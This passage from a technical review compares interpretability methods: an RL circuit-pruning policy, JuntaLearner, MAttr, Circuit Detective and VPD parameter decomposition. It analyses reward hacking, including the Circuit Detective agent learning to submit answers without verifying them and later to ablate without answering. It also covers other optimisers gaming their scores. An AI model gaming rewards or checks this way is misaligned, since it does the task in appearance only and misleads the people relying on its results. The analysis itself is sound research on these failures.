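Here k is the number of edges left, K is 3,000 and τ is the target faithfulness. The first term grows as the circuit shrinks. The second term is a penalty that applies only when f is below τ.

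As an illustration, suppose w = 1, λ = 10 and f is exactly on target. Cutting ten edges raises the first term by 10/3,000, so the agent gains 0.0033 if f does not fall. If the cut lowers f to 0.01 below target, the penalty is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the agent loses about 0.097 overall. Khadka actually set λ to 5, which halves the penalty to 0.05, but that is still 15 times the gain from the cut.

This is a form of reward shaping, which gives an agent intermediate rewards so that it doesn't have to wait until the end to learn how it did. Shaping often goes wrong because agents find ways to collect these rewards without completing the task. Rewards defined as changes in a potential Φ are safer because they add up over an episode to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, whatever happened in between, so the agent can gain only by ending with a better circuit. Khadka also discounts later rewards by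 1% per step, which favours cutting early. Because the penalty depends on the total shortfall, small losses can't accumulate unnoticed as they can in ACDC.

Exceeding the target adds no reward, and f can't rise above 1, so the agent has no incentive to build a circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. The agent can still go below the target if it removes enough edges. With λ = 5, losing 0.01 of faithfulness lowers the reward by as much as removing 150 edges raises it, so the agent gains whenever it can remove more than 150 edges for each 0.01 lost. Khadka set each target to the faithfulness of the full candidate set, and chose K so that this would reach 0.9 for every behaviour. Two of the final circuits ended at 0.89.

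### Twelve behaviours in training, seven held out

Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours at once, using four phrasings each of indirect-object sentences, year spans and the Docstring task. Khadka used proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The seven held-out behaviours were gendered pronouns, subject-verb agreement, acronyms, two kinds of syllogism, country capitals and multiple-choice questions. These differ from the training set much more than a new phrasing would, which makes them a fair test of transfer.

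Khadka froze the policy's weights, ran it several times on each of the seven held-out behaviours, and kept the most faithful result. Khadka then gave the policy a short "warm start" of 80 further rounds of training on each behaviour separately. This left faithfulness the same or better on all seven. It changed the size of most circuits only modestly, but the circuit for the simple syllogism shrank from 1,175 edges to 290 while f rose from 0.826 to 0.92.

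High faithfulness on a new behaviour is weak evidence of transfer, because the 3,000 candidates are already faithful and any large enough subset of them passes. Khadka points this out and compares circuit sizes instead. Policies trained from random initialisation on each held-out behaviour, for 200 rounds against the transferred policy's 80, produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger (median 1.65). On six of the seven behaviours, the larger circuits were at best about as faithful. So something carried over, presumably a way of pruning, since the agent can't see the prompts.

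The table compares the policy with ACDC and EAP-IG on ten behaviours. The first three are training behaviours. For ACDC and EAP-IG, the table gives the smallest circuit that reached f = 0.9, and for the policy it gives the circuit the policy returned. "Passes" are runs of GPT-2.

| Behaviour | ACDC edges | ACDC passes | EAP-IG edges | Policy edges | Policy f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 0.96 |
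| Year spans | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 0.98 |
| Docstring | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 | 725 | 0.89 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 | 0.99 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 | 6,590 | 700 | 440 | 0.94 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 3,401 | 100 | 445 | 0.96 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | not reached | 290 | 0.92 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 9,782 | 2,000 | 700 | 0.94 |
| Country capital | not reached (best f 0.72) | 5,171 | not reached | 650 | 0.89 |
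| Multiple choice | 217 | 9,599 | 2,000 | 700 | 0.93 |

ACDC found smaller circuits than the policy on nine of the ten behaviours, typically about a quarter of the size. It failed on country capitals, where the policy came close to the target. EAP-IG needs by far the least compute, since it selects from scores it has already computed, and it does well when a few edges produce the behaviour. When the behaviour depended on more edges, EAP-IG either needed most of the candidates or never reached 0.9. Switching its metric from the logit difference to KL mostly changed which behaviours it failed on.

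The policy uses about 2,500 passes per behaviour, fewer than ACDC in every row, but that figure leaves out training, which took about 600,000 passes. It also leaves out the warm start used to find the circuits listed for the seven held-out behaviours. The warm start adds about 40,000 passes for each, more than ACDC used on any of them. Khadka claims no saving in total compute and says that the policy underperforms on both size and compute.

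### What the validity checks exclude

Khadka checked the circuits in three ways that played no part in the reward.

The necessity check removes the circuit and measures the faithfulness of what is left. The result was near zero, as expected if the behaviour depends on the circuit. This check addresses the main weakness of the pruning reward, which is that the policy can keep head A and prune an equally capable B. If that had happened, B would still have produced the behaviour after the circuit was removed, and f would have stayed high. The near-zero scores therefore make a complete backup outside the circuit unlikely. They don't show that the circuit is specific to the behaviour, because removing a head like C would also make the behaviour collapse.

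For the specificity check, Khadka scored random circuits of the same size, and these were unfaithful too. This rules out that any few hundred edges would do. The name "specificity" can mislead, because the check doesn't test whether the circuit also serves other tasks. The first version's reward measured something like that by subtracting general damage.

The third check counts how many of the components that people had found by hand appear in the circuit. Six held-out behaviours have such a list, and the circuits contained most or all of it, from 11 of 12 components for subject-verb agreement to 7 of 7 for gendered pronouns. This evidence is useful because it comes from outside the reward, but it's weaker than it looks. GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges connect 158 nodes, so an average node has about 400 edges attached to it. A random set of 390 edges, the size of the final pronoun circuit, has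 about a 99% chance of including at least one edge attached to a given average node. If a head counts as recovered whenever the circuit includes one of its edges, a random circuit would do nearly as well. The count would be stronger evidence for a circuit of ACDC's size, or if it were reported alongside the same count for random circuits.

Khadka also tested whether the agent improves on the EAP-IG ranking it was given, and it does. At equal size, the agent's circuit was at least as faithful as the top-scoring EAP-IG edges on nine of ten behaviours, and the warm start corrected the exception. Between 30% and 50% of the edges the agent kept were not among those top-scoring edges, and deleting them lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours.

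The agent can choose only from the top 3,000 edges in the EAP-IG ranking, so it can never recover an edge that EAP-IG wrongly places lower. Khadka left out induction (continuing a repeated sequence) because its faithful circuit in GPT-2 small needed around 16,000 candidate edges. The ten behaviours in the table are therefore ones where EAP-IG had already done much of the discovery. Beating a plain ranking also doesn't show that *training* was needed, because the agent receives the true f after every cut and the ranking gets no such feedback. The obvious comparison would be ACDC run on the same 3,000 candidates, since Syed and colleagues recommend filtering by a ranking first and then running ACDC. This would need no training and at most about 3,000 passes for each threshold, close to what the policy uses.

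### Learning from removal, and learning from what remains

Other researchers optimise the causal score without an agent, using gradient descent to learn a ranking of components for one behaviour at a time. Two methods from autumn 2026 optimise opposite interventions, much as the two versions of *MechRL* do.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduced JuntaLearner, which learns from the effect of removing heads. It gives each head a probability of entering a set, samples sets using those probabilities, patches the heads in each set with values from the corrupted prompt, and measures how far the logit difference falls. It then raises the probabilities of heads whose inclusion in a set makes the fall larger. The sets start large, so that effects that depend on several heads can show up, and shrink during training. This is close to training a policy, except that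 a single draw replaces a sequence of actions.

The method can also hold heads downstream of the removed set at their original values, so that backup heads can't compensate for the removal. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers in GPT-2 small on their own, the score was 0.14, against 0.74 for the backup name movers, so a reward based on such single measurements would have been higher for the backups. When scores were averaged over sets, with some downstream heads held at their original values, the name movers ranked higher, at 1.16 against 0.60 for the backups.

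Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) does the reverse and patches everything outside the circuit. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, adapted the learned mask described in the previous section. Each component i has a score sᵢ, and at every training step the method draws a random budget k and sets the mask to

mᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), with c chosen so that the mᵢ add up to k

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With three components scored 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Since the budget changes all the time, the scores have to produce a good circuit at every size, and researchers no longer need to tune a separate sparsity penalty.

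Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored both methods, and several older ones, on five tasks in each of three models. They used three measures, averaged over circuit sizes with extra weight on small circuits. "Removal" is the share of the task effect that disappears when the circuit goes. "Net" is close to the reward in Khadka's first version:

Net = min(1, removal on this task) − average over other tasks of max(0, removal on that task)

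The cap stops a circuit from scoring higher by doing more damage than removing every head does. The floor stops improvement on one unrelated task from offsetting harm to another.

| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

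Each learned method does relatively well on the intervention it trained on. JuntaLearner beat MAttr on removal in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task, while MAttr did better on faithfulness in 8. EAP-IG's results show why a damage reward needs the subtraction. On Qwen3, it matched the best methods on removal for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three because the same heads kept ranking highest for different tasks.

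JuntaLearner beats exact patching of single heads by only 0.01 in a comparison meant to show the value of scoring heads together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also report a "tuned" version with scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but they chose its settings separately for each task and measure using the very score they then report, a small case of optimising the metric that inflates the result. The practical gain is speed on a large model, since training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task with Llama 3.1, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. Holding every eligible downstream head in place lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, even though it seems like the right remedy for backups. The tests let backups respond freely, so they may favour a method that also does so in training.

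MAttr shows more clearly what happens when the training objective and the benchmark coincide. Arora and colleagues trained it to maximise the logit difference, which the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses to compute CPR. It took first place on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. An exact copy of the model scores 1, so MAttr's circuits favour the right answer, on average, more than five times as strongly as the models they come from.

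This is a success for someone who wants the components that help most with a task, but the circuits describe the model poorly. In a separate comparison on the benchmark's public test set, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that MAttr's released circuits had an average distance from the model (CMD) of about 0.92, against 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Arora and colleagues recognise that the logit difference has no upper limit, and they add a measure of how often the circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one, on which MAttr also does well. MAttr also stays ahead of JuntaLearner on the public test set when faithfulness is capped at 1, because its circuits become faithful at smaller sizes. The method therefore has merit beyond the overshoot, but CPR alone doesn't separate that merit from the overshoot.

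Arora and colleagues also trained MAttr by reinforcement learning, with a judge model's score of the output as the reward. They used it to find which weight changes from fine-tuning account for a model's refusals. The ranking can also transfer a little between tasks. Scores learned on subtraction worked well on addition and on sums with months, since the tasks share some heads. Arora and colleagues leave it to future work to train a network that produces such scores directly for new tasks, which would take less compute to achieve what Khadka wanted from a policy.

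### When the agent chooses its own experiments

Khadka's agent doesn't choose whether to run an experiment, because GPT-2 runs after every cut, but Circuit Detective leaves that choice to its agent. The blog post *Can an LLM Learn to Investigate Another LLM?* describes Circuit Detective, which one developer built in under 48 hours for a 2026 hackathon. It tackles a toy problem, and the two failures discussed below each rest on 48 test episodes, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the failures are instructive and easy to understand.

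The agent is a language model with 2 billion parameters that can call tools to rank the heads of a small transformer by how they behave, ablate a head, measure the baseline, or submit an answer. Its first task was to find the main induction head in a two-layer model, and the answer was always the same head. After 64 steps of supervised training on example solutions and 200 steps of reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 79.2% of episodes, up from 10.4%. It had learned to submit the top entry of the ranking, and it ablated a head in only 6.2% of episodes.

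The developer then changed the reward so that the agent got full credit only if it had ablated the head it submitted and seen the behaviour drop. A correct answer without that evidence still got a little credit. The agent named the right head in 83.3% of episodes, which would have looked like success on a benchmark that graded only answers, but it had not verified the answer this way in any of them.

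In the next attempt, the developer added a large bonus for ablating and a severe penalty for submitting an unverified answer. The agent ablated in 95.8% of episodes and submitted an answer in 2.1%, but it still produced no verified answers.

The training algorithm helps to explain why the agent got stuck. Group relative policy optimisation runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose it runs eight at a time. If all eight ablate and stop, they earn the same bonus, so none is above average and the agent learns nothing from the group. When only 2% of attempts end in a submission, about 85% of such groups contain no submission, and the few submissions that occur may be wrong or unverified. Unlike with Khadka's potential, the agent keeps the bonus however the episode ends, so stopping early is a safe way to earn reward.

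Three changes fixed this. The environment now sent a message, once the agent had ablated all the candidates, that the next step was to submit. The developer also trimmed the environment's messages to match the format of the supervised examples, and added many examples of submitting to the supervised set, so that 864 of its 1,152 records showed a submission. On a simplified task, the final version reached 97.7% verified success over 256 episodes.

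Reinforcement learning contributed very little of that. Supervised training had already brought the agent to 94.9% in the environment with the new message, and 300 steps of reinforcement learning added 2.8 percentage points, or about seven episodes out of 256, which could be chance. The developer acknowledges that most of the gain came from the supervised examples. The message's contribution is harder to determine because the successful run introduced both together. In the published example, the message has a field for the head to submit as well as the name of the tool, so the agent could finish correctly by copying. The budget of four tool calls also allows only one sensible sequence, which is to inspect, ablate both candidates and submit. The agent followed it in 251 of the 256 episodes.

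When the developer randomised which head was correct, the agent learned to submit often or to ablate often, but not to ablate first and then submit. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it solved no episodes. Circuit Detective is therefore good evidence that a reward for correct answers can produce an agent that answers without investigating, and that a bonus for investigating can produce one that investigates without answering, but it offers little evidence that a small model can learn to investigate.

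### Whether causal importance works as a reward

The score works as a training reward if it applies to the whole set of components and stops rising once the circuit matches the model. Khadka's policy learned to prune using such a score, and the circuits it found passed checks that weren't part of the reward. MAttr left out the upper limit and overshot. A reward for damaging performance on a task also needs an upper limit, and it has to subtract harm to other tasks.

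Khadka's agent is also fairly safe because it can only delete edges, so it can't write a helpful value into the model. *HyperDAS* (2025) gives its learner more freedom. It trains a second network to choose which of a model's internal representations carry a concept, and to learn the directions within them to intervene on. It achieved the best results on its benchmark, but a learner that can construct its own intervention can earn a high causal score by creating the effect. The paper warns that supervised learning of this kind can produce false positives, because the trained intervention may steer the model instead of revealing what was there.

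There is less reason to think that the training is worth the compute. By Khadka's figures, ACDC averages about 8,300 passes per behaviour and the frozen policy about 2,500. The policy would have to be used on roughly a hundred behaviours to save as many passes as the 600,000 used to train it, and its circuits would still be larger. With the warm start, it would never save that many. A policy makes sense only if it transfers to many more behaviours, and on models where a search from scratch takes too much compute. Khadka tested seven held-out behaviours, all on GPT-2 small.

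Khadka proposes training a model to predict how each cut would change f, so that the agent could plan over all 32,000 edges without running GPT-2 every time. Something similar is already possible for single patches. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained language models to predict whether patching activations from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" would change the answer. Every trained model beat its untrained version, which mostly guessed. The test had equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, so a model couldn't score well by always giving the same reply.

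Training a model to predict causal effects is safer than using them as a reward, because each example has a correct answer that the model can't influence. This no longer holds if an agent then optimises the predicted effects. The agent would tend to make cuts that do more damage than predicted, and with 32,000 edges to search it would probably find some. Running GPT-2 on the finished circuit would reveal the error and would take only one more pass per prompt.

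## Learning causal importance while taking a model's weights apart

The searches and agents described so far choose among parts that the architecture supplies, such as heads and edges. These parts may not match the model's computations, since several heads can share one computation and one head can contribute to many. Parameter decomposition learns the parts as well as their importance. Gradient descent splits the weights into pieces while training a function to predict how necessary each piece is on each input. The optimiser can therefore improve its score by changing what counts as a part, which Khadka's agent could not do.

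*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version called SPD and tested it on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) made the test of importance stricter and applied the resulting method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a small language model.

### Pieces, masks and losses

A weight matrix W turns an activation vector x into another vector, Wx. Both methods write the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, the simplest matrices there are:

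W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece measures how far x points along v and outputs that multiple of u. If v = (1, 0), u = (0, 2) and x = (3, 5), the piece measures 3 and outputs 3u = (0, 6). The sum may contain more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition.

A second network, the causal importance function, gives every piece a value g between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 0 is a prediction that switching the piece off, wholly or partly, would leave the model's output unchanged. A value of 1 is a prediction that the piece has to stay fully on. To test these predictions, the method multiplies each piece by a mask

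m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always gets a mask of 1. A piece with g = 0.2 can get any mask from 0.2 to 1, and one with g = 0 can get any mask at all. The learned masks used in circuit discovery apply the learned number itself. Here the number sets only the lowest value that the mask may take, and the output has to survive every value above it.

Training balances two opposing losses. The reconstruction loss is the KL divergence between the full model's output and its output with pieces masked. The minimality loss sums gᵖ over all pieces, which pushes the importances towards zero. A further penalty keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original weights.

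The exponent p affects whether the minimality loss is lower when importance is split between redundant pieces or concentrated in one. Suppose A and B are now two pieces, either of which is enough to produce a behaviour. Giving both an importance of 0.5 satisfies the reconstruction loss, because their masks never add up to less than 1. With p = 2, the minimality loss for this split is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, compared with 1 when A has an importance of 1 and B has 0. With p = 0.4, the loss for the split is about 1.52, while the loss for relying on A alone is still 1. VPD starts training at p = 2, which is easier to optimise, and steadily lowers it to 0.4. Relying on A alone still leaves out the backup, as ACDC does, because B can take any mask without harm once A has an importance of 1.

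### Empty ways to a good score

Each loss, on its own, has a solution that explains nothing. With only the reconstruction loss, the importance function could output 1 for every piece on every input. All the masks would then be 1, so the pieces would add up to the original matrix and the output would match perfectly. With only the minimality loss, the function could output 0 everywhere, and the penalty would be zero whatever the masked model produced.

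Using both losses together still leaves a loophole if pieces can be any size. One could treat the whole model as a single piece with an importance of 1, which would give perfect reconstruction with only one piece active on any input. Restricting pieces to rank one rules this out, but two unrelated computations can still share a piece. For example, if one reads from v₁, the other reads from v₂, and both write to the same direction u, their sum is u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which is also rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where certain pieces seemed to serve one purpose when the number they read was strongly positive and an unrelated purpose when it was strongly negative.

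The minimality loss does not favour separating such a pair. If the combined piece is fully important at 500 token positions, and each of its halves would be at 250, the total is 500 either way. VPD therefore adds a frequency penalty of s × log₂(1 + s) for each piece, where s is the sum of gᵖ over the positions in the batch. The penalty is 500 × log₂(501), about 4,484, for the combined piece and 500 × log₂(251), about 3,986, for the two halves together, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty. (The actual loss divides these values by the number of positions.) Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, and they say the field has no general measure of how simple a piece of computation is.

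### Two pieces that cancel

The mask rule requires much more than a good match with all the unimportant pieces switched off. Suppose the logit for "John" is 5, piece A adds 3 to it, and piece B subtracts 3. With masks a and b, the logit is 5 + 3a − 3b.

| Piece A (+3) | Piece B (−3) | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 5 |
| off | off | 5 |
| off | on | 2 |
| on | off | 8 |

A test that removes both pieces together compares only the first two rows and finds no change, so the optimiser can give both pieces an importance of 0 and avoid the minimality penalty on either. Anyone who relied on that explanation would expect an edit to A to do nothing on this sentence, but it could move the logit by 3.

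Under the mask rule, two pieces with an importance of 0 have masks that vary independently, so the test also covers the last two rows and every partial setting. The optimiser then has to mark both pieces as important or change them so that they no longer cancel.

Circuit scores have the same weakness when they overwrite everything outside the circuit at once. This may have raised the score of the naive indirect-object circuit, because the heads it left out pushed both for and against the right name, so their effects could cancel.

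Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme way to exploit joint removal. Their example decomposition has one piece for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. A last piece, which is never important, makes the total equal the real weights. With every unimportant piece switched off, this decomposition reproduces every output in the training set, but it is a lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the model. The mask rule excludes it because the pieces for other texts may also be switched on, which would spoil the output.

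### Random partial ablation

No one can test every combination of masks, so SPD draws each r at random between 0 and 1 and trains the pieces to reproduce the output under the resulting masks. One draw per training step was enough. For the cancelling pair, random masks shift the logit by 1 on average, so the error raises the loss and training can correct it.

SPD did very well on toy models. One of them represents five features in two dimensions, so the correct decomposition is known to have one piece for each feature. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey allowed 20 pieces. SPD used five, which pointed in almost exactly the true directions, and the other 15 shrank to a negligible size.

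A harder toy model computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function, but found that the matrix leading out of them acts as a single block. An earlier method had split the outgoing matrix into 100 parts too. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think this happened because the number of parts allowed to be active at once was badly chosen. They had not been sure in advance which answer was right, so they base their argument on SPD's closer match to the model's computations.

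SPD has a sensitive setting of its own, the weight on the minimality loss. When it was too low, a single input feature activated many pieces. When it was too high, importances fell well below 1 and reconstruction got worse. The outgoing matrix also broke up into about 100 pieces, but in a LessWrong post that shares the VPD paper's title, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team traces this to a mathematical error that let importances drop slightly below zero. The optimiser could then use negative masks, which don't correspond to any real ablation.

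*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to a small transformer that continues repeated sequences. Such a model works in two steps. First, the token after the first occurrence of a repeated token attends back to that occurrence. Then the second occurrence attends to the token that followed the first. The decomposition had one piece of the query weights for each step, active almost only at the position that attends in that step. One of the pieces of the key weights was also active at about 18% of random positions.

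### Ablations chosen to do most damage

Random masks become a weak test when a model has many pieces. Suppose the single cancelling pair is replaced by 100 pairs, each with one piece that adds 0.3 to the logit and one that subtracts 0.3. Random masks typically move the logit by only about 1.2, because most of the errors offset one another. Switching on every positive piece and switching off every negative one moves it by 30. Random draws would practically never produce that setting, so a decomposition can score well on average and still have very large errors that training never corrects.

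Bushnaq and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried random ablation on language models. When they trained without an adversary, they could find permitted masks that made the decomposed model's output worse than random. VPD therefore adds an adversary. The importance function first predicts g for every piece. Gradient ascent then adjusts the values of r, within the range 0 to 1, to increase the reconstruction loss. Finally, gradient descent changes the pieces and the importance function to reduce the loss under those masks. VPD also keeps the random masks, with equal weight, partly to prevent training from stalling early on.

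Running a thorough attack at every training step would take too much compute, so VPD keeps one set of attacking values throughout training and improves it by three steps each time. The attack therefore builds up over many batches of text. The decomposition might game this setup by trapping those values where the attack is weak, which would keep the loss low. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start a fresh attack on every batch and give it more steps. At the end of training, the loss was 0.57 against the persistent attack and 0.93 against fresh ones. Training also masks only a random subset of the matrices at each step, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

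Bushnaq and colleagues keep another score out of training, which measures how closely the decomposition matches the original model when only the important pieces are on. Most readers would probably want to see that score first, because it describes the explanation as people will use it. Bushnaq and colleagues report that they could make it almost perfect by training on it, but that this would not mean the decomposition had captured more of the model. Because they left it out, it still works as a held-out check.

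Compared with an otherwise identical run without the adversary, adversarial training improved the match to real text most when r was small, that is, when the unimportant pieces were almost completely off. Random masks rarely cover this case because, with thousands of pieces, the random values always average close to one half.

### The test on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 28 million of the 67 million parameters in a four-layer model, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed 38,912 pieces for the 24 matrices they decomposed. About 10,000 pieces were used, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero at each token position.

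The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the original model had the same cross-entropy.

| Which pieces are on | Cross-entropy | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
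| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the 205 pieces labelled important raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so the pieces labelled unimportant make some difference. The reduced model gives the right token a probability about a fifth lower, in geometric average, than the full model does. That is a good result with only 2% of the pieces in use. But the full model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after an eighth of its training, so whatever it learned later depends partly on pieces that the explanation leaves out.

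In SPD, the importance function was a tiny network for each piece, which took as input only the number that the piece reads. In VPD, it is a single transformer that takes as input the activations entering all 24 matrices. From the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. A network of that size could in principle compute the model's answer itself and encode it in its choice of pieces, much as the lookup table does. The main protection against this is the requirement that the output be preserved when other pieces are turned back on.

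A comparison with transcoders suggests that the protection works to some extent. A transcoder is a network that learns to imitate an MLP layer using a few active features from a large dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders trained, like VPD, on the model's final output. Some transcoders learned from the original model's activations, and others from activations that already contained the errors of earlier replacements. The best raised cross-entropy by 0.18 when tested under the conditions they had trained in, compared with 0.42 for VPD. Those trained on original activations raised it by about 2.9 to 3.5 when tested under the other condition. VPD raised it by roughly 0.32 to 0.42 in every version of the test. The transcoders had partly learned to compensate for the errors they met in training, which improved their score without making them describe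 the layer more accurately.

VPD also gains little from the extra capacity that transcoders exploit. When the team doubled or quadrupled the number of available pieces, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 (on a slightly different count), while transcoders used nearly every available feature. A narrower piece that fits only a few inputs interferes on all other inputs, because the masks can switch it on there.

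### How much robustness to ask for

The decomposition does much worse against a determined attack. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a fresh adversary different numbers of steps to look for damaging masks:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that guessed uniformly among its 50,277 possible tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps the masked model therefore does far worse than uniform guessing, even though the adversary can ablate only what the importance function marks as unnecessary.

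Bushnaq and colleagues want robustness mainly so that small explanations can be combined into larger ones. Suppose one set of pieces explains the model's output on a sentence about John and Mary, and another explains its output on a sentence about a war. Combining the sets explains both outputs only if neither set disrupts the output on the other's sentence. If a decomposition isn't robust in this way, its separate explanations can't be merged.

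Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A model in superposition holds many circuits that are idle on a given input, and each of them leaks a little noise. The total noise stays small because the positive and negative contributions roughly cancel. An unrestricted adversary can keep the positive ones and remove the negative ones, as with the 100 pairs above. To be robust to this, the importance function would have to mark every idle circuit as important, and the explanation would no longer be short. They concede that idle circuits slightly affect the output, but they accept an explanation that omits these circuits because the omission matters only for very particular ablations and inputs.

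For this reason the evaluation makes the adversary use the same values of r for all 128 texts in a batch. The adversary then can't tailor its masks to the noise in any one text and has to find faults that affect many of them, so the figure of 25.3 is harder to attribute to noise alone. But the adversary can still set tens of thousands of values, so it may partly be fitting the peculiarities of those 128 texts. Applying the masks found on one batch to fresh texts would help to show how much of the figure comes from such fitting.

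Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest judging it by how the decomposition will be used. An engineer who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the pieces that matter only in biological contexts, and needs the model to behave as before elsewhere. The mask that removes those pieces is very unlikely to match one that an adversary found after 160 steps of searching. This standard is reasonable for a person making a few edits, but weaker if a program searches through many edits for the one that scores best, because that optimisation could lead to the settings where the decomposition fails. The team expects that better training could achieve much higher robustness.

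In their post, the team goes further and says that adversarial ablation was important for finding which parts really mattered to particular outputs. They think this casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which use random or resampled ablations or look for the largest set of parts they can remove. The cancelling pair shows that the worry is sound in principle, but worst-case tests on published circuits are needed to learn how often it affects them.

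### Whether the pieces are the model's own

Two runs of VPD that differ only in their random seed produce rather different pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each rank-one piece with its closest counterpart in another run, and the average cosine similarity was 0.28, where 1 means identical and untrained pieces score 0.01. Comparing the directions that the pieces read and write separately gives a higher similarity, about 0.5. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations, reach 0.61 to 0.81. The team suggests that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, low losses don't show that a particular piece is *the* mechanism behind a behaviour.

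An outside test was less favourable. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, ran VPD on one matrix from each of three models, GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They then showed a language model five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. VPD's pieces scored 37% on GPT-2, 20% on Gemma and 22% on Qwen. VPD's developers had greatly improved its score in their own version of this test by ignoring very small importances, but doing so here didn't raise the score clearly above chance on the two larger models.

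Cao and colleagues also tested whether removing pieces could change a chosen feature without disturbing others. With VPD's pieces, this was no more precise than removing the same number of pieces at random. Bushnaq and colleagues had successfully changed the emoticons their model predicts, but they call that example cherry-picked.

These results aren't conclusive. Cao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they trained on 2 billion tokens of text, against about 13 billion in the original VPD run. VPD's developers also say it needs careful tuning for each new model. Still, the results don't support the post's claim that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

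Their alternative, ASPD, ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. It scored 57% to 68% on the odd-one-out test, and its edits aimed at a single feature were 2.7 to 6.7 times as precise as random ones. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's ablation losses, found mixed or harmful effects on these measures, and left the losses out. But neither measure would detect two pieces that cancel. During training, ASPD switches off all its inactive pieces at once. This is the only ablation test certain to miss a cancelling pair of inactive pieces, because removing a +3 and a −3 together leaves the total unchanged.

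## When the best-scoring explanation is wrong

Testing the members of a cancelling pair separately exposes them, but other false explanations pass stricter tests. A search that keeps the best-scoring candidate can select a false explanation for several reasons. The score may be too weak to distinguish true explanations from false ones. The class of candidates may be so broad that it contains a good fit for any network, even one that has learned nothing. Or several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. In all the cases below, the network stays frozen and only the explanation changes.

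### A direction that creates its own effect

An attention head or an MLP layer usually carries several kinds of information at once, so replacing its whole output is a blunt test. Researchers can instead patch along a single direction in its activation space. Let v be a vector of length 1, and let p be an activation's position along it (the dot product of the two). To patch from run A into run B, move B's activation h along v until its position matches A's, and leave everything else alone:

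h_new = h_B + (p_A − p_B) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to adjust the direction v until the patch changes the network's output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. Success is supposed to show that the network stores the hypothesised variable along v.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show how the search can succeed with a direction that the network doesn't use. For example, a layer might have two coordinates, a and b. Coordinate a carries the information, since it is −1 on one prompt and 1 on the other, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Changing b would change the output, but b is 0 on every prompt. Patching either coordinate alone does nothing, because a doesn't affect the output and patching b replaces 0 with 0.

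Now patch from (−1, 0) into (1, 0) along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The two positions along v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so p_A − p_B = −√2 and

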